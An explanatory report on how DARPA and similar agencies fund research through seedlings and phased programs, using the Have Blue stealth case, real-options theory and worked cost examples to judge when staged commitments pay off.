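# DARPA Seedlings and Phased Program Funding as Staged Research Options

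## How DARPA and similar agencies fund research in stages

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is part of the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. It funds research on technology that is too risky or too far off for the armed services to fund. The department set it up in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and its mission is still to create technological surprise for others and prevent it at home. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the President has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027. Its funding helped produce the internet, precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft.

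DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It works mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and federal laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). At the time, about 100 program managers oversaw an annual budget of roughly $3 billion, or about $30 million each on average. DARPA reported about 250 research programs and about 220 government employees on a web page archived in 2016, though the number of programs may have changed since.

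Several governments and departments have copied the arrangement, creating what are called ARPA-style agencies. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, funds high-risk energy technology. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), under the Director of National Intelligence, funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research in many fields, including AI safety.

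### The units of funding and who decides on them

ARPA-style agencies divide their spending into a few standard units, though their terminology varies slightly (ARPA-E has "program directors" where DARPA has program managers).

| Term | Meaning | Who decides at DARPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seedling | A small, short study that tests whether an idea deserves a full program | A program manager usually finds the money for it |
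| Program | A time-limited effort with one technical goal, usually made up of several projects | The program manager proposes it; the office director and the agency director approve it |
| Project | The work of one funded team | The program manager chooses among proposals with a panel of government experts |
| Performer | The company, university or laboratory that carries out a project under contract | Performers answer a public call for proposals |
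| Phase | A funded stage of a program with its own budget, length and targets | The program manager sets it out in the program's plan |
| Gate | The decision between phases to continue, change or stop | The program manager judges progress; both directors must agree to end a project |

The program manager is the central figure at DARPA. At the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, program officers generally inherit their programs and must send proposals to panels of outside scientists, whose rankings largely determine which proposals are funded. A DARPA program manager creates programs and may ignore peer review altogether, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ranka's *DARPA*, an essay on his five years as a program manager there, compares the manager to a company's chief executive and finance chief, and the two directors to its board. The directors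 review progress against the goals and measures in the original proposal, and can end the program, correct its course or add money.

Windham (2019) adds in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* that the agency has no separate evaluation or audit office. Program managers and office directors judge the work continuously, and the agency formally reviews every program once a year. Windham thinks this works because the people at all three levels are technical experts who can tell whether a team is making progress. But the person who conceived and argued for a program also supplies much of the evidence on whether it should continue. Two directors can check this conflict of interest if they are willing to overrule a colleague.

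DARPA can stop projects more easily because it has no laboratories. When a project ends, its contract ends, and the agency has no building to close and no scientists of its own to reassign. Windham attributes the agency's ability to change subjects quickly to this and to the limited length of its programs.

Some programs fund several teams to try rival approaches to the same problem, so the agency can drop the weaker ones at the end of a phase, a step funders call down-selection. In other programs, each team builds a different part of one system, such as the sensors, the software or the airframe. Cutting one of those teams saves little if the others cannot finish without it.

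DARPA appoints new program managers for two years and may extend the appointment to four, according to its *What is a Program Manager?*. Programs last three to five years on average, according to DARPA's *our research*, a page archived in 2016. Ranka allows about six months from the director's approval to the first day of research, but his steps take seven and a half to eight months if they run one after another: a month to write the call for proposals, 45 to 60 days for teams to answer it, two months to evaluate the answers, and three to sign contracts. A manager can therefore spend a third of a first appointment getting one program under way, and many programs must outlast their designer's time at the agency. The successor then decides whether and how to continue, according to Windham, so in practice a change of manager adds an unplanned gate.

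The agency also makes staged decisions across programs. A promising seedling can lead to a program, and a promising program can lead to a follow-on program with a new budget and often a new manager. The agency can therefore fund a technology for decades through programs that each last a few years, without committing to decades of funding in advance.

### One case from start to finish: Have Blue

The Have Blue program built the first prototype of a stealth aircraft. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, by Cheney and Van Atta, reconstructs its history and those of eight other programs.

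By the early 1970s Soviet air defences had improved so much that American planners doubted their aircraft could get through. In 1974 Chuck Myers, who directed air warfare programs in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, told Robert Moore of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office about an idea for a combat aircraft that radar would barely detect. It would rely on its shape and coatings alone, with no other aircraft to jam enemy radar. Shortly afterwards Myers's superior, Malcolm Currie, sent out a memo that complained of too little innovation in defence research and invited radical ideas. Moore proposed the stealth aircraft.

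He assigned Ken Perko, a newly recruited program manager who had worked on low-visibility drones for the Air Force, to find designs. Perko went directly to the aircraft makers. Most offered slight improvements on existing practice, but DARPA wanted to cut an aircraft's radar signature by a factor of ten or more. The agency paid for small preliminary studies at Grumman, McDonnell-Douglas and Northrop. It then narrowed the field for the first time, giving formal study contracts to McDonnell-Douglas and Northrop, and to Hughes for its knowledge of radar, but not to Grumman.

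Lockheed was on neither list, because DARPA did not think of it as a maker of tactical aircraft. The company heard about the studies while they were under way and asked to join without payment. George Heilmeier, then DARPA's director, agreed. This cost the agency almost nothing, and Lockheed eventually won. A funder that chooses carefully among its candidates can still miss the best one if it settles the list too early.

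By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs that could be built soon. Perko, Moore and Heilmeier had to choose between stopping at paper studies and paying for something far more expensive. They concluded that only a full-scale flight demonstration would convince anyone. But Heilmeier would not go ahead unless the Air Force backed the program, since only the Air Force could turn a prototype into a weapon.

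The Air Force was reluctant because it expected a stealthy aircraft to give up too much speed and manoeuvrability, and it had other projects to protect, above all the fighter that became the F-16. Currie met with the Air Force chief of staff, General David Jones, and they agreed that the Air Force would support the program as long as the money did not come out of its existing ones. Phase II began in 1976 on those terms.

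Lockheed won the only Phase II award, leaving one of the two designs in development. Cheney and Van Atta attribute the choice partly to the record of Lockheed's "Skunk Works", the division that had built the SR-71 spy plane on schedule and in secret. So DARPA was judging the team as well as the design. Funding only one design also meant that DARPA would have no second prototype in progress if Lockheed's aircraft failed.

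The aircraft flew successfully in 1977. Based on those results, William Perry, who had taken over Currie's responsibilities that year, decided to skip the usual development and prototyping stage and go straight to a working weapon. The Air Force took over the program under the name Senior Trend and aimed to have aircraft in service within four years. The first F-117A arrived in 1981, and the Air Force had deployed 59 by 1990.

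At each step the agency committed more money and kept fewer firms, and it knew more than it had at the step before, which is the attraction of staging. It is harder to say how much the early studies saved, because Cheney and Van Atta give no cost for any phase. The decisions also involved more than technical judgment. The hardest gate, in 1975, required a future customer's consent, and it took a senior Pentagon official to obtain it.

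### Which DARPA to copy

Have Blue is a poor guide to how DARPA usually works. It was so secret that only about a dozen officials knew of it, and the idea came from above, whereas DARPA program managers are usually described as coming up with their own programs. Cheney and Van Atta conclude from their nine cases that DARPA has no single process. Practice depends on the office, the director and the maturity of the technology.

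The Defense Sciences Office, which works closest to basic research, fits the usual description best. Douglas Cochran, a program manager there, heard the Stanford mathematician Gunnar Carlsson lecture on using topology (the mathematics of shape) to find patterns in large data sets, and got him seedling money. The results were good enough for Cochran's colleague Benjamin Mann to win the director's approval for a full program. The Tactical Technology Office, which ran Have Blue, builds larger systems and takes more direction from senior officials.

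Individual directors have mattered as much as offices. In 1978 a program manager turned down Abraham Karem's proposal for a long-endurance drone. The director, Robert Fossum, had heard the same presentation, overruled him and paid for the work from his own office's funds. That work eventually led to the Predator drone. Anthony Tether, director from 2001, helped shape many programs. In a May 2026 speech, reported by Zoldi in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*, the current director, Stephen Winchell, described leaders who stay close to every effort and ask whether it is moving fast enough and taking the right kind of risk.

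DARPA directors have disagreed about how to treat missed milestones. Windham reports that some would not hold projects to their original milestones, which were sometimes unrealistic. Others made program managers get formal approval before changing one. An outsider who copies DARPA's use of milestones could adopt either rule, and the two rules would lead to quite different decisions about whether to fund a project's next stage.

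Cheney and Van Atta therefore ask would-be imitators, "which DARPA does one want to copy?" They offer three candidates: the agency of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which supported whole industries such as semiconductors; the Defense Sciences Office, which starts from opportunities in fundamental science; and the two offices that build systems to meet a well-defined need. They add that a new organization might learn more from DARPA's early years, before a community of researchers had grown up around it. They conclude that imitators should copy the agency's flexibility and let directors choose their own methods, because this has worked at DARPA.

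That last step is weaker than the rest of their study. They chose cases they could get information on, and they acknowledge that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures. Nine such cases can show that practice varies, but not that the variety caused the success or that one way of starting a program is better than another.

Anyone who funds alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, faces this choice. Much of the field resembles the work of the Defense Sciences Office in that the ideas come from researchers and nobody can yet specify the finished product. Have Blue's gates depended on a physical quantity that every team could measure and an Air Force that could take over the aircraft, and an alignment funder may lack both. Without them, would paying for a small study first, and then for a program in phases that the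 funder can stop, produce better research for the money than committing the whole sum at the start?

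## Working out what a staged commitment is worth

A seedling can be worth paying for even when the program it might lead to looks like a bad investment, because the small study gives the funder information and the funder can stop if the results are discouraging. Economists call this freedom to stop a real option.

The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a fixed date, in return for a small upfront payment. If the share price rises above the fixed price, the holder buys and gains the difference. Otherwise the holder lets the option lapse and loses only the upfront payment. With a seedling, the study's cost is the upfront payment, the program's cost is the fixed price, and the gate is the funder's deadline for deciding.

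### Where the idea comes from

In *Determinants of corporate borrowing*, Myers (1977) used the term "real options" and argued that many corporate assets, especially growth opportunities, resemble call options because their value depends on whether the company later chooses to invest. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed a broader theory for decisions that are hard to reverse and have uncertain results.

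Some uncertainty goes away without any action by the investor. A company unsure about fuel prices, for example, can wait and see. With technical uncertainty, somebody usually has to do part of the work to find out whether the rest is feasible. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, explain that the first kind favours waiting and the second favours investing early, but in steps. An early payment may also secure access to the later opportunity, according to *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017). A research funder therefore has less reason to pay for a seedling if another laboratory will soon answer the same question and publish the result.

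Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, applied this reasoning to research. The US Department of Energy sponsored an earlier version of the paper (1979). In their model, a project passes through stages in a fixed order, and the funder can stop at any time. Each stage costs money that the funder cannot recover and reveals something about the final benefit, which arrives only if the project completes every stage.

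They assume that the possible benefits follow a bell curve, and that uncertainty about them shrinks in proportion to the cost still to come. The funder should then continue as long as

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y ~ N(0, σ²).

Here C is the expected cost of finishing, μ is the expected benefit, and σ is the standard deviation of the benefit, a measure of its uncertainty. The right-hand side is the average of the part of a bell curve with centre zero and standard deviation σ that lies above μ. With no uncertainty, this becomes the ordinary rule that the benefit must at least equal the cost.

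More uncertainty lowers the expected benefit needed to justify continuing. If a project has $20 million left to spend and a standard deviation of $20 million, the rule is to continue whenever the expected benefit is above about $6 million. The threshold is well below the remaining cost because the funder will probably stop before spending the whole $20 million. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is slightly below zero.

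The result depends on the team learning steadily as it spends the money. Roberts and Weitzman admit that little is known about how uncertainty falls in most projects. If a team can learn nothing important until its final test, the funder has no good reason to stop earlier, and the rule overstates the value of starting.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the method to a real decision, whether the US government should subsidize liquid fuel made from coal. They considered a $10 billion development program, using data from 1980, and estimated that the fuel would cost $44 a barrel, when oil cost $30. Under their rule, the program was worth starting if the fuel was expected to cost at most $11 a barrel more than oil, because the government could stop if costs stayed high. The gap of $14 was too large, but it would narrow if oil prices rose faster than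 the fuel's cost. If half of that cost rose in line with oil and the other half stayed constant, oil prices had to grow by more than 3.2% a year to justify the program.

They concluded that the government should start, and should drop the work if the prospects didn't improve. But the $11 limit depended on their estimate of how much uncertainty the program would remove, which they inferred from published remarks and conversations with energy specialists.

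### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how a seedling can pay for itself. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of success, a full program costs $20 million, success is worth $150 million to the funder, and the funder cares only about the average result. Funding the program directly is worth 0.10 × 150 − 20, or −$5 million, so the funder should turn it down.

Now suppose that a seedling costs $0.5 million and the funder starts the program only if the seedling passes. The study can be wrong in two ways. It can fail an idea that would have succeeded, which leads to a false stop, or pass an idea that will fail, which leads to a false pass. Let t be the share of good ideas that pass and f the share of bad ideas that pass. Staging is then worth, in millions of dollars,

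0.10 × t × (150 − 20) − 0.90 × f × 20 − 0.5 = 13t − 18f − 0.5.

If t is 0.8 and f is 0.2, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Seedling passes | Seedling fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The idea would succeed | 8% of cases: the program gains $130 million | 2% of cases: a false stop forgoes $130 million |
| The idea would fail | 18% of cases: a false pass loses $20 million | 72% of cases: stopping avoids a $20 million loss |

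The staged approach is worth $6.3 million, $11.3 million more than funding the program directly. Almost all of the advantage comes from the bottom right cell, where the funder avoids programs that would have failed.

A pass raises the chance of success from 10% to about 31%, and a fail lowers it to just under 3%. A $20 million program breaks even at a 13.3% chance of success, so it is worth funding only after a pass. If both results were above or both below 13.3%, the study would not change the decision and would be a waste of money.

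Even here, the funder can expect only two or three out of ten such seedlings to pass and fewer than one to produce a successful program. Weitzman and colleagues warn against treating the money spent on a first stage as wasted when the project stops there, because the chance to stop made the project worth starting.

The $150 million is the funder's judgement of what success is worth, because most research results, unlike shares, have no market price. The figure does not need to be precise. With the other numbers unchanged, staging is the best choice for any value of success between about $71 million and $715 million. Below that range the funder should do nothing, and above it the funder should skip the seedling and go straight to the full program.

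### When a seedling is worth its cost

The study has to distinguish good ideas from bad ones, because staging always loses money in this example if both kinds pass equally often (t = f). But the study doesn't have to be very accurate. If 80% of good ideas pass, the seedling pays for itself as long as fewer than 55% of bad ideas pass.

Weitzman and colleagues express the same condition in terms of money. In their two-stage example, the first stage costs K₁ and the second K₂. The first stage brings good or bad news with equal probability, which moves the expected reward R up or down by σ₁. If the funder has to commit everything at the start, R must exceed K₁ + K₂. If it can stop after bad news, it needs only

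R + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂.

The funder can therefore accept an expected reward that is lower by σ₁ − K₁, the size of the news minus the cost of getting it, so a study with a predictable result adds nothing even if it is cheap.

Funders will find t harder to estimate than f. They see their false passes because they pay for the programs that fail, but they rarely learn about false stops because nobody finishes the work. A funder that looks only at its failed programs will tend to make its seedlings too strict.

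Staging is also worthwhile only if the second stage is expensive. If a program has a 10% chance of success and success is worth $150 million, a seedling improves on direct funding only when the program costs more than about $4.7 million. For a $2 million program, direct funding is worth $13 million and staging about $11 million. Small research grants may not need a separate feasibility study, because the grant is already a cheap test.

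The funder's initial estimate of the chance of success matters just as much. The next table varies that estimate and keeps the original costs, value and test accuracy.

| Chance of success before the seedling | Direct funding | Staging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −$12.5 million | $0.9 million |
| 10% | −$5.0 million | $6.3 million |
| 20% | $10.0 million | $17.1 million |
| 30% | $25.0 million | $27.9 million |
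| 50% | $55.0 million | $49.5 million |

Staging is best for ideas with between about a 4% and a 37% chance of success. At 50%, stopping good ideas by mistake costs an average of $13 million, while stopping bad ones saves only $8 million. Such an idea still has a 20% chance of success after failing its seedling, which is enough to justify the program. Stopping it would be against the funder's interests, so the funder should skip the seedling.

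A funder must also have money for the program when a seedling passes. If the chance of having that money is only 50%, the seedling's value falls from $6.3 million to $2.9 million. Ten seedlings cost $5 million, but the programs that follow will cost $52 million on average. A funder that spends most of its budget on seedlings will find promising ideas that it can't afford to develop.

The calculation ignores time, and Weitzman and colleagues also leave the best timing and speed of development out of their model. A seedling delays the program, which matters if a competitor or an outside deadline makes a late result less useful. In the example, the funder can accept a fairly long delay, because success could lose just over half its value before staging stopped being worthwhile. There is less room for delay if the idea was already worth funding directly.

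The same approach applies to gates inside a program, though late gates save less. Before a $20 million program begins, the funder needs a 13.3% chance of success to justify it. When only $5 million is left to spend, a 3.3% chance is enough. A funder can therefore be right to finish a program whose odds would not have justified starting it. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls this "rational escalation" when there are sunk costs, meaning money that can't be recovered. A gate is worth most when the funder uses it to test the most doubtful part of an idea before paying for the expensive parts.

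It is less clear how many gates a program needs. Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four possible stopping points would be about as good as continuous review, but they did not show this, and their calculations for a single stopping point give some reason for caution. When the government could stop only after spending the whole subsidy, the cost gap it could accept fell by more than half in every case they tried.

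### Whether the funder will actually stop

So far the example has assumed that the funder stops every time a seedling fails. Suppose instead that it continues a share k of the failures anyway, and picks them no better than at random. Each failure that it continues adds some chance of rescuing a good idea, but usually leads to another failed program. The value of staging becomes

6.3 − 11.8k.

This reaches zero when k is about 0.53. At that point the funder turns about 65% of its seedlings into programs, instead of the 26% that pass. If it continues them all, it loses $5.5 million per idea, which is worse than funding the programs directly because it has also paid for the seedlings.

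Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that organizations often find it hard to stop projects. In their view, splitting a large payment into smaller ones creates flexibility only if the organization can abandon the later payments. The holder of a financial option has an easy decision because the share has a visible market price, the holder cannot change that price, and the option has an expiry date. A research project may have none of these advantages. Its value depends partly on the team's own efforts, and much of the evidence comes from people who want to continue.

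Failure is also hard to prove. If a team misses a target, the funder learns only that this team could not reach it with the time and money it had. The team can reply, perhaps correctly, that it needs another year or a different method, or that its technology would suit another use. The team has more of these replies available when it is freer to change the project's goals.

Adner and Levinthal add that people in the same organization see the decision differently. An executive with many projects can lose one without much harm, while the manager of that project may lose a career opportunity. They call this the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". Managers at one technology company used "death row" for projects that the company had formally decided to end but that kept surviving. DARPA's program managers face the same conflict of interest.

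Their remedy is to set targets and deadlines in advance and limit how far a project may change direction. They acknowledge that a project can fail at its original goal and still discover something valuable, which a strict rule might throw away. They therefore think real options suit well-defined investments, such as an overseas factory or a technology licence, better than open-ended development.

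McGrath and colleagues reply that this definition is too narrow. An organization can also respond to news by expanding, shrinking or redirecting a project, and these choices have value too. They also object to fixing the criteria at the start, when people know least. They compare a project to a ship looking for gold along an uncharted river. The captain has a general destination and a rough time limit but must choose a course as the river comes into view.

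They regard a failure to stop as a fault of management and no reason to reject the theory. They list practices that make stopping easier, such as announcing a spending limit publicly and having someone other than the person who started the project review it. McGrath had also advised a company team that planned a large investment in Bluetooth. The team switched to small markets that it could serve with existing equipment, and the company later closed the venture and moved the work into one of its business units. This shows that a staged plan can be easier to redirect, but it is a single case, reported by the team's own adviser.

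Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answered that their critics were treating a strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation. The worked example supports them. Suppose a funder continues 30% of its failed seedlings, which makes each seedling worth about $2.8 million. A stricter rule could reduce that share to zero, but it might also lead reviewers to reject more good ideas. If the share of good ideas that pass fell from 80% to below about 53%, the stricter rule would leave the funder worse off.

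A failed seedling can reveal a better direction, as McGrath and colleagues point out, but the funder can still stop the original idea and judge the new one separately. If the new idea has a 10% chance of success, it deserves another $0.5 million seedling rather than a $20 million program. The funder then keeps the discovery without treating it as proof that the first idea passed. Judging the two ideas separately works best early, before the funder has a large team under contract and must choose between paying it to wait and letting it go.

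Research on companies gives staging some support. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, found that companies that committed money in sequence had higher sales of new products. It found no direct effect on sales from a small first commitment or a willingness to move money between projects when each was considered separately. The better results might also reflect other differences between the companies, and product sales are a poor guide to the value of early research. Two decades after the original exchange, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024) wrote in *Real Options* that challenges remained over the value and proper use of the approach.

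Public research agencies can let their staff end projects or change project budgets and timelines, as ARPA-E does. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that ARPA-E's staff respond more to poor performance than to strong performance. But strict gates may also affect which ideas researchers propose. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) cites research suggesting that exploratory work needs tolerance for failure and long time horizons. If researchers respond to gates by proposing safer ideas, more seedlings may pass, but each success may be worth less.

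## Commissioning a seedling

A program manager usually commissions a seedling to fill a gap in the case for a full program. The manager may think a new method will work but have no evidence to show the two directors who must approve the money. DARPA's guide for small businesses describes seedlings as small projects of six to nine months that move an idea from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

To reach "mere doubt", the team only has to give a sceptical expert a reason to stop dismissing the idea, not prove that it works. Even after a pass, most of the programs in the worked example would fail.

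Small studies also suit managers whose plans change after they arrive. Candidates pitch a program at their job interview. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, estimates in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that nine times out of ten they later modify or drop the idea. He ran a couple of small pilot programs on AI tools for scientific modelling before he won approval for a large program on the subject.

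### The Heilmeier questions

To win approval, a manager should be able to answer a list of questions that Heilmeier, the director at the time of Have Blue, developed. Cheney and Van Atta reproduce eight of them. Here they are in shortened form, with what a study of a few months can reasonably add to each answer:

| Question | What a seedling can add |
| --- | --- |
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Little, because the manager needs to know this before commissioning the study |
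| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Measurements of where current methods fail |
| What is new, and why should it succeed? | A first experiment, calculation or simulation |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | An estimate of the possible gain, but no proof that anyone will use the result |
| What are the risks? | A list of the hardest parts and a test of at least one |
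| How much will it cost? | A better estimate, if the study uses realistic equipment or data |
| How long will it take? | A rough idea of the pace of progress |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Measures of progress and realistic targets |

In its *Strategic Technology Office-wide Innovation Solutions Opening Announcement* (2025), DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, which develops military systems, asks for studies that help a manager answer three of these questions: why an approach should succeed, what the risks are and what difference the result would make.

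IARPA has used seedlings to work on some of the other questions. Its archived list, *Seedling Information*, includes a study in which the research institute SRI International set out to measure the causes of errors in speech recognition software. In another, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was to define measures of quality for tools that build statistical models automatically. IARPA (2017) also invited proposals on measurement alone, such as ways to estimate how many cyber-attacks a detection system misses. It explained that some programs might have to wait until someone found a way to measure performance.

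DARPA doesn't always ask outsiders all eight questions. In a presentation for researchers, Tompkins (2017) left out the questions about risks and exams and added one about whether the work could transition to a user. The two omitted questions are the most likely to make a team plan for a bad result.

### From an abstract to an award

Researchers usually begin by talking to a program manager, which both DARPA and IARPA encourage. They then submit a short abstract under an office-wide call, a standing invitation for ideas that don't fit any current program. The Strategic Technology Office accepts three-page abstracts at any time until 31 October 2027, and normally gives priority to short exploratory work, such as an analytical study or a proof-of-concept experiment.

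DARPA excludes ideas that would only slightly improve existing practice or that already have government funding. An idea must also match the expertise and interests of one of the office's managers, so a good idea submitted to an open call can fail because no manager wants it.

If the office likes the abstract, it asks for a written or oral proposal. It can then specify the challenges, scope and deliverables, so the manager can turn the team's idea into a study of the question that is holding up a program. The office judges technical merit first, then relevance to DARPA's mission, and price last. It warns that too much emphasis on cost could encourage teams to offer low-risk ideas and assign junior staff.

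IARPA's 2017 procedure was similar but slightly looser. IARPA recommended a conversation and an abstract of up to five pages, but required only the proposal, with a technical section of up to 15 pages.

DARPA's Biological Technologies Office tried to get from call to contract in about eight weeks. According to DARPA's *Seedling Week* (2024), the office opened the call on 31 January and gave teams two weeks to send an abstract. It promised replies by 23 February, and full proposals were due by 18 March. In the week of 25 March, each remaining team would give a 30-minute talk and answer questions for 15 minutes. The office planned to tell the team its decision the same day and sign the contract that afternoon, so each team needed someone available with authority to sign.

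Speed matters because a DARPA manager's first appointment lasts two years. If the award takes two months, the study six to nine months and the program launch another six to eight, the whole process takes 14 to 19 months. A manager who takes a year to find the right question will probably need an extension to see the program start.

### Sizes and variants

DARPA's general guide gives no price for a seedling, but individual calls set limits. Seedling Week capped government funding at $500,000 per award and allowed up to six awards. IARPA's *Seedlings*, updated in May 2026, puts the cost at less than $1 million and the typical length at nine to 12 months. The dollar figures are ceilings, and the average award may be much smaller.

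Two other DARPA offices have used targeted calls, in which the office chooses a narrow topic and invites teams to work on it. DARPA's *Microsystems Exploration* (2024) describes the Microsystems Technology Office's version, and DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2025) describes the Defense Sciences Office's. Both offices wanted to learn whether an area was ready for more investment.

| Scheme | Limit per award | Length | What can follow |
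| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedling Week, DARPA | $500,000 of government money | Depends on the proposal | Ideas for new programs |
| Microsystems Exploration, DARPA | $2 million, including any share the team pays | Up to 24 months in total | A proof of concept, then possibly more prototype work |
| Disruptioneering, DARPA | Varies by topic | Varies by topic | A second phase, if the topic includes one |
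| Seedlings, IARPA | Less than $1 million | Usually 9–12 months | Possibly a full program |

A two-phase Microsystems Exploration award puts a seedling and its first gate into one contract. Phase 1 is a feasibility study, and Phase 2 is a proof of concept that DARPA can fund as a contract option, depending on the team's Phase 1 performance and the money available. This avoids a second competition, but the team reporting on feasibility stands to receive the Phase 2 money if its report is favourable. At IARPA, a later program goes through a separate call that other teams can enter, so a seedling team has less to gain from a favourable report, though it may still hope to win the program.

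Both targeted schemes give teams at most 60 days to respond and aim to make an award within 120 days of "idea inception", which DARPA defines as the date it posts the topic. The 120 days therefore exclude the time a manager spends choosing the topic and getting it approved.

Some seedlings are much larger. In the 1990s Stuart Wolf, a DARPA program manager, started what he called a "super-seedling" with $5 million for devices that use the magnetic properties of electrons. IBM, Motorola, Cornell University and a smaller company took part. The work produced magnetic sensors and a new kind of computer memory, and grew into a ten-year program called Spintronics. The companies paid 20% of the cost in the first year and most of it by the end. IARPA also used the term "super-seedling" for a 24-month biotechnology program due to end in May 2025. When seedlings are this large, an outsider can't infer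 much from the label about how far the funder has committed itself.

### Two seedlings that led to programs

Gunnar Carlsson's topological data analysis project, the Defense Sciences Office example mentioned earlier, grew out of personal connections. The National Science Foundation was already funding Carlsson's work in pure mathematics. Benjamin Mann, who then worked at the foundation, had studied under the same adviser as Carlsson. Mann arranged for Carlsson to lecture there on possible uses of the mathematics in data analysis, and for Douglas Cochran of DARPA to attend. Mann and Cochran already ran a joint program for their agencies.

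Cochran liked Carlsson's ideas. He also wanted to bring Mann to DARPA, and used the prospect of a larger program to attract him. With Cochran's advice, Mann had a fairly complete proposal by the time he met Tether, then DARPA's director. The seedling found patterns in a data set that existing methods had missed, which helped Mann win approval for a multi-year program.

The comparison with existing methods made this a better test than a simple demonstration. But Cheney and Van Atta don't give the study's cost or length, or say whether Cochran and Mann had agreed beforehand on what result would count as failure. One data set also can't show how often the method would outperform existing ones. Tether had another reason to approve the program, since finding patterns in large data sets could help with counter-terrorism, a priority after 2001. A disappointing seedling might have stopped the program,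 but the history doesn't show whether it would have.

Most of the people involved also stood to gain from a good result. In 2008 Carlsson and some of his former students or junior researchers founded a software company, Ayasdi, to use the methods. Mann became a vice president there after leaving DARPA in 2010. Cheney and Van Atta describe a close network in which managers fund researchers they know and recruit their own successors. Here the network found a promising idea quickly but gave nobody a strong reason to look for the method's weaknesses.

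In Dynamic Deep Displays, a seedling on IARPA's archived list, Sandia National Laboratories tested light-sensitive materials for three-dimensional displays viewable without special glasses. Over 12 months, brightness, image speed and energy efficiency each increased tenfold. The study also helped IARPA work out what a display would need for several analysts to use it together, and many of those requirements went into a full program called Synthetic Holographic Observation. IARPA calls this a good example of how a seedling can help create a program. Its entry doesn't cover whether analysts ever got a usable display.

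A seedling can also lead to a change in the planned design. S2 Corporation was developing an optical device to search very fast data streams for patterns. In the first year it found the limits of its original design, which used one hologram at a time, and proposed combining holograms at several angles. By month 15 it had demonstrated this with three angles. The work had run past IARPA's usual 12 months, and the entry lists no later program.

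### Choosing the call and the number of teams

An open call can bring in ideas a manager would not have thought to ask for. A targeted call makes the results easier to compare, because every team works on the same question, but the funder may have chosen the wrong question. An open call can also favour early applicants. When IARPA invited seedlings related to the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, Catherine Cotell, its deputy director of research, told Federal News Network that reviewers would judge proposals in rounds. She expected there might be no money left for the later rounds.

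The choice of reviewers matters too. In 1989 DARPA received 87 proposals for a program on high-definition displays. Reviewers from the Army, Navy and Air Force chose three technologies and rejected several newer ones. Cheney and Van Atta observe that each service tended to prefer technology it was already involved with. The program manager, Marko Slusarczuk, thought one of the rejected ideas, a Texas Instruments projector that used tiny mirrors, deserved a chance. He consulted a colleague, gave the company part of the money it needed and added more the following year. Most cinemas later used the technology. The case shows that expert reviewers can reject a good idea, but one success doesn't show that program managers choose better on average.

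A funder must also decide whether to fund more than one team. IARPA gave two companies, Language Computer Corporation and Lymba, seedlings with the same description: detecting emerging events in news reports and other text. A second team helps the funder judge whether a poor result is due to the idea or the team.

A second seedling may add only modest value if both teams test the same method. Suppose each seedling is as accurate as in the worked example and the two teams' errors are independent. One pass and one fail then leave the chance of success at 10%, where it started, so the funder should start the program only if both teams pass. Two seedlings at once are worth about $6.6 million, compared with $6.3 million for one. Paying for the second only after the first has passed raises the value to about $7.0 million, but the decision takes longer. Two teams with different methods are closer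 to two separate ideas, and the funder should judge each on its own result.

### Studies that sell a program

IARPA officials have described the purpose of a seedling in two ways. Federal Times' *IARPA funding brings ideas from disbelief to doubt* (2016) quotes the agency's website, which described seedlings as a way to help determine whether a three-to-five-year program is warranted. Cotell told Federal News Network that "the whole point" was to try to grow an idea into a longer program. A study that ends in a decision to stop is a success under the first description but looks like a failure under the second.

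The same tension exists at DARPA. Elliott told Statecraft that managers "sell" their programs to the agency's leaders. A manager who needs approval may commission a study of the easy part of an idea, or choose data on which the method is sure to do well. The leaders then see an encouraging result whether or not the idea is sound.

IARPA treated experimental results as optional in one study. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was to look at ways of searching image databases by reading a person's brain activity. IARPA said the study's reports could cover the state of the art, the formulation of a program, the design of experiments and "maybe some experimental results". Such a study can help a manager plan, but without an experiment it gives the funder little reason to change its mind.

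DARPA's selection rules can add to the problem. Under both the Seedling Week call and the Strategic Technology Office's current call, reviewers look for proposals in which "a final outcome that achieves the goal can be expected". This is reasonable if the goal is to answer a question. But if the goal is a working device, reviewers will favour ideas they already expect to succeed, which have less need of a seedling.

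Microsystems Exploration and Disruptioneering both pay fixed sums when a team completes agreed milestones. If a milestone requires a large improvement in performance, a team that finds the idea doesn't work may lose money by reporting it. A funder can avoid this by paying for a completed test, whatever the result, and writing down beforehand which results would lead it to stop funding the work.

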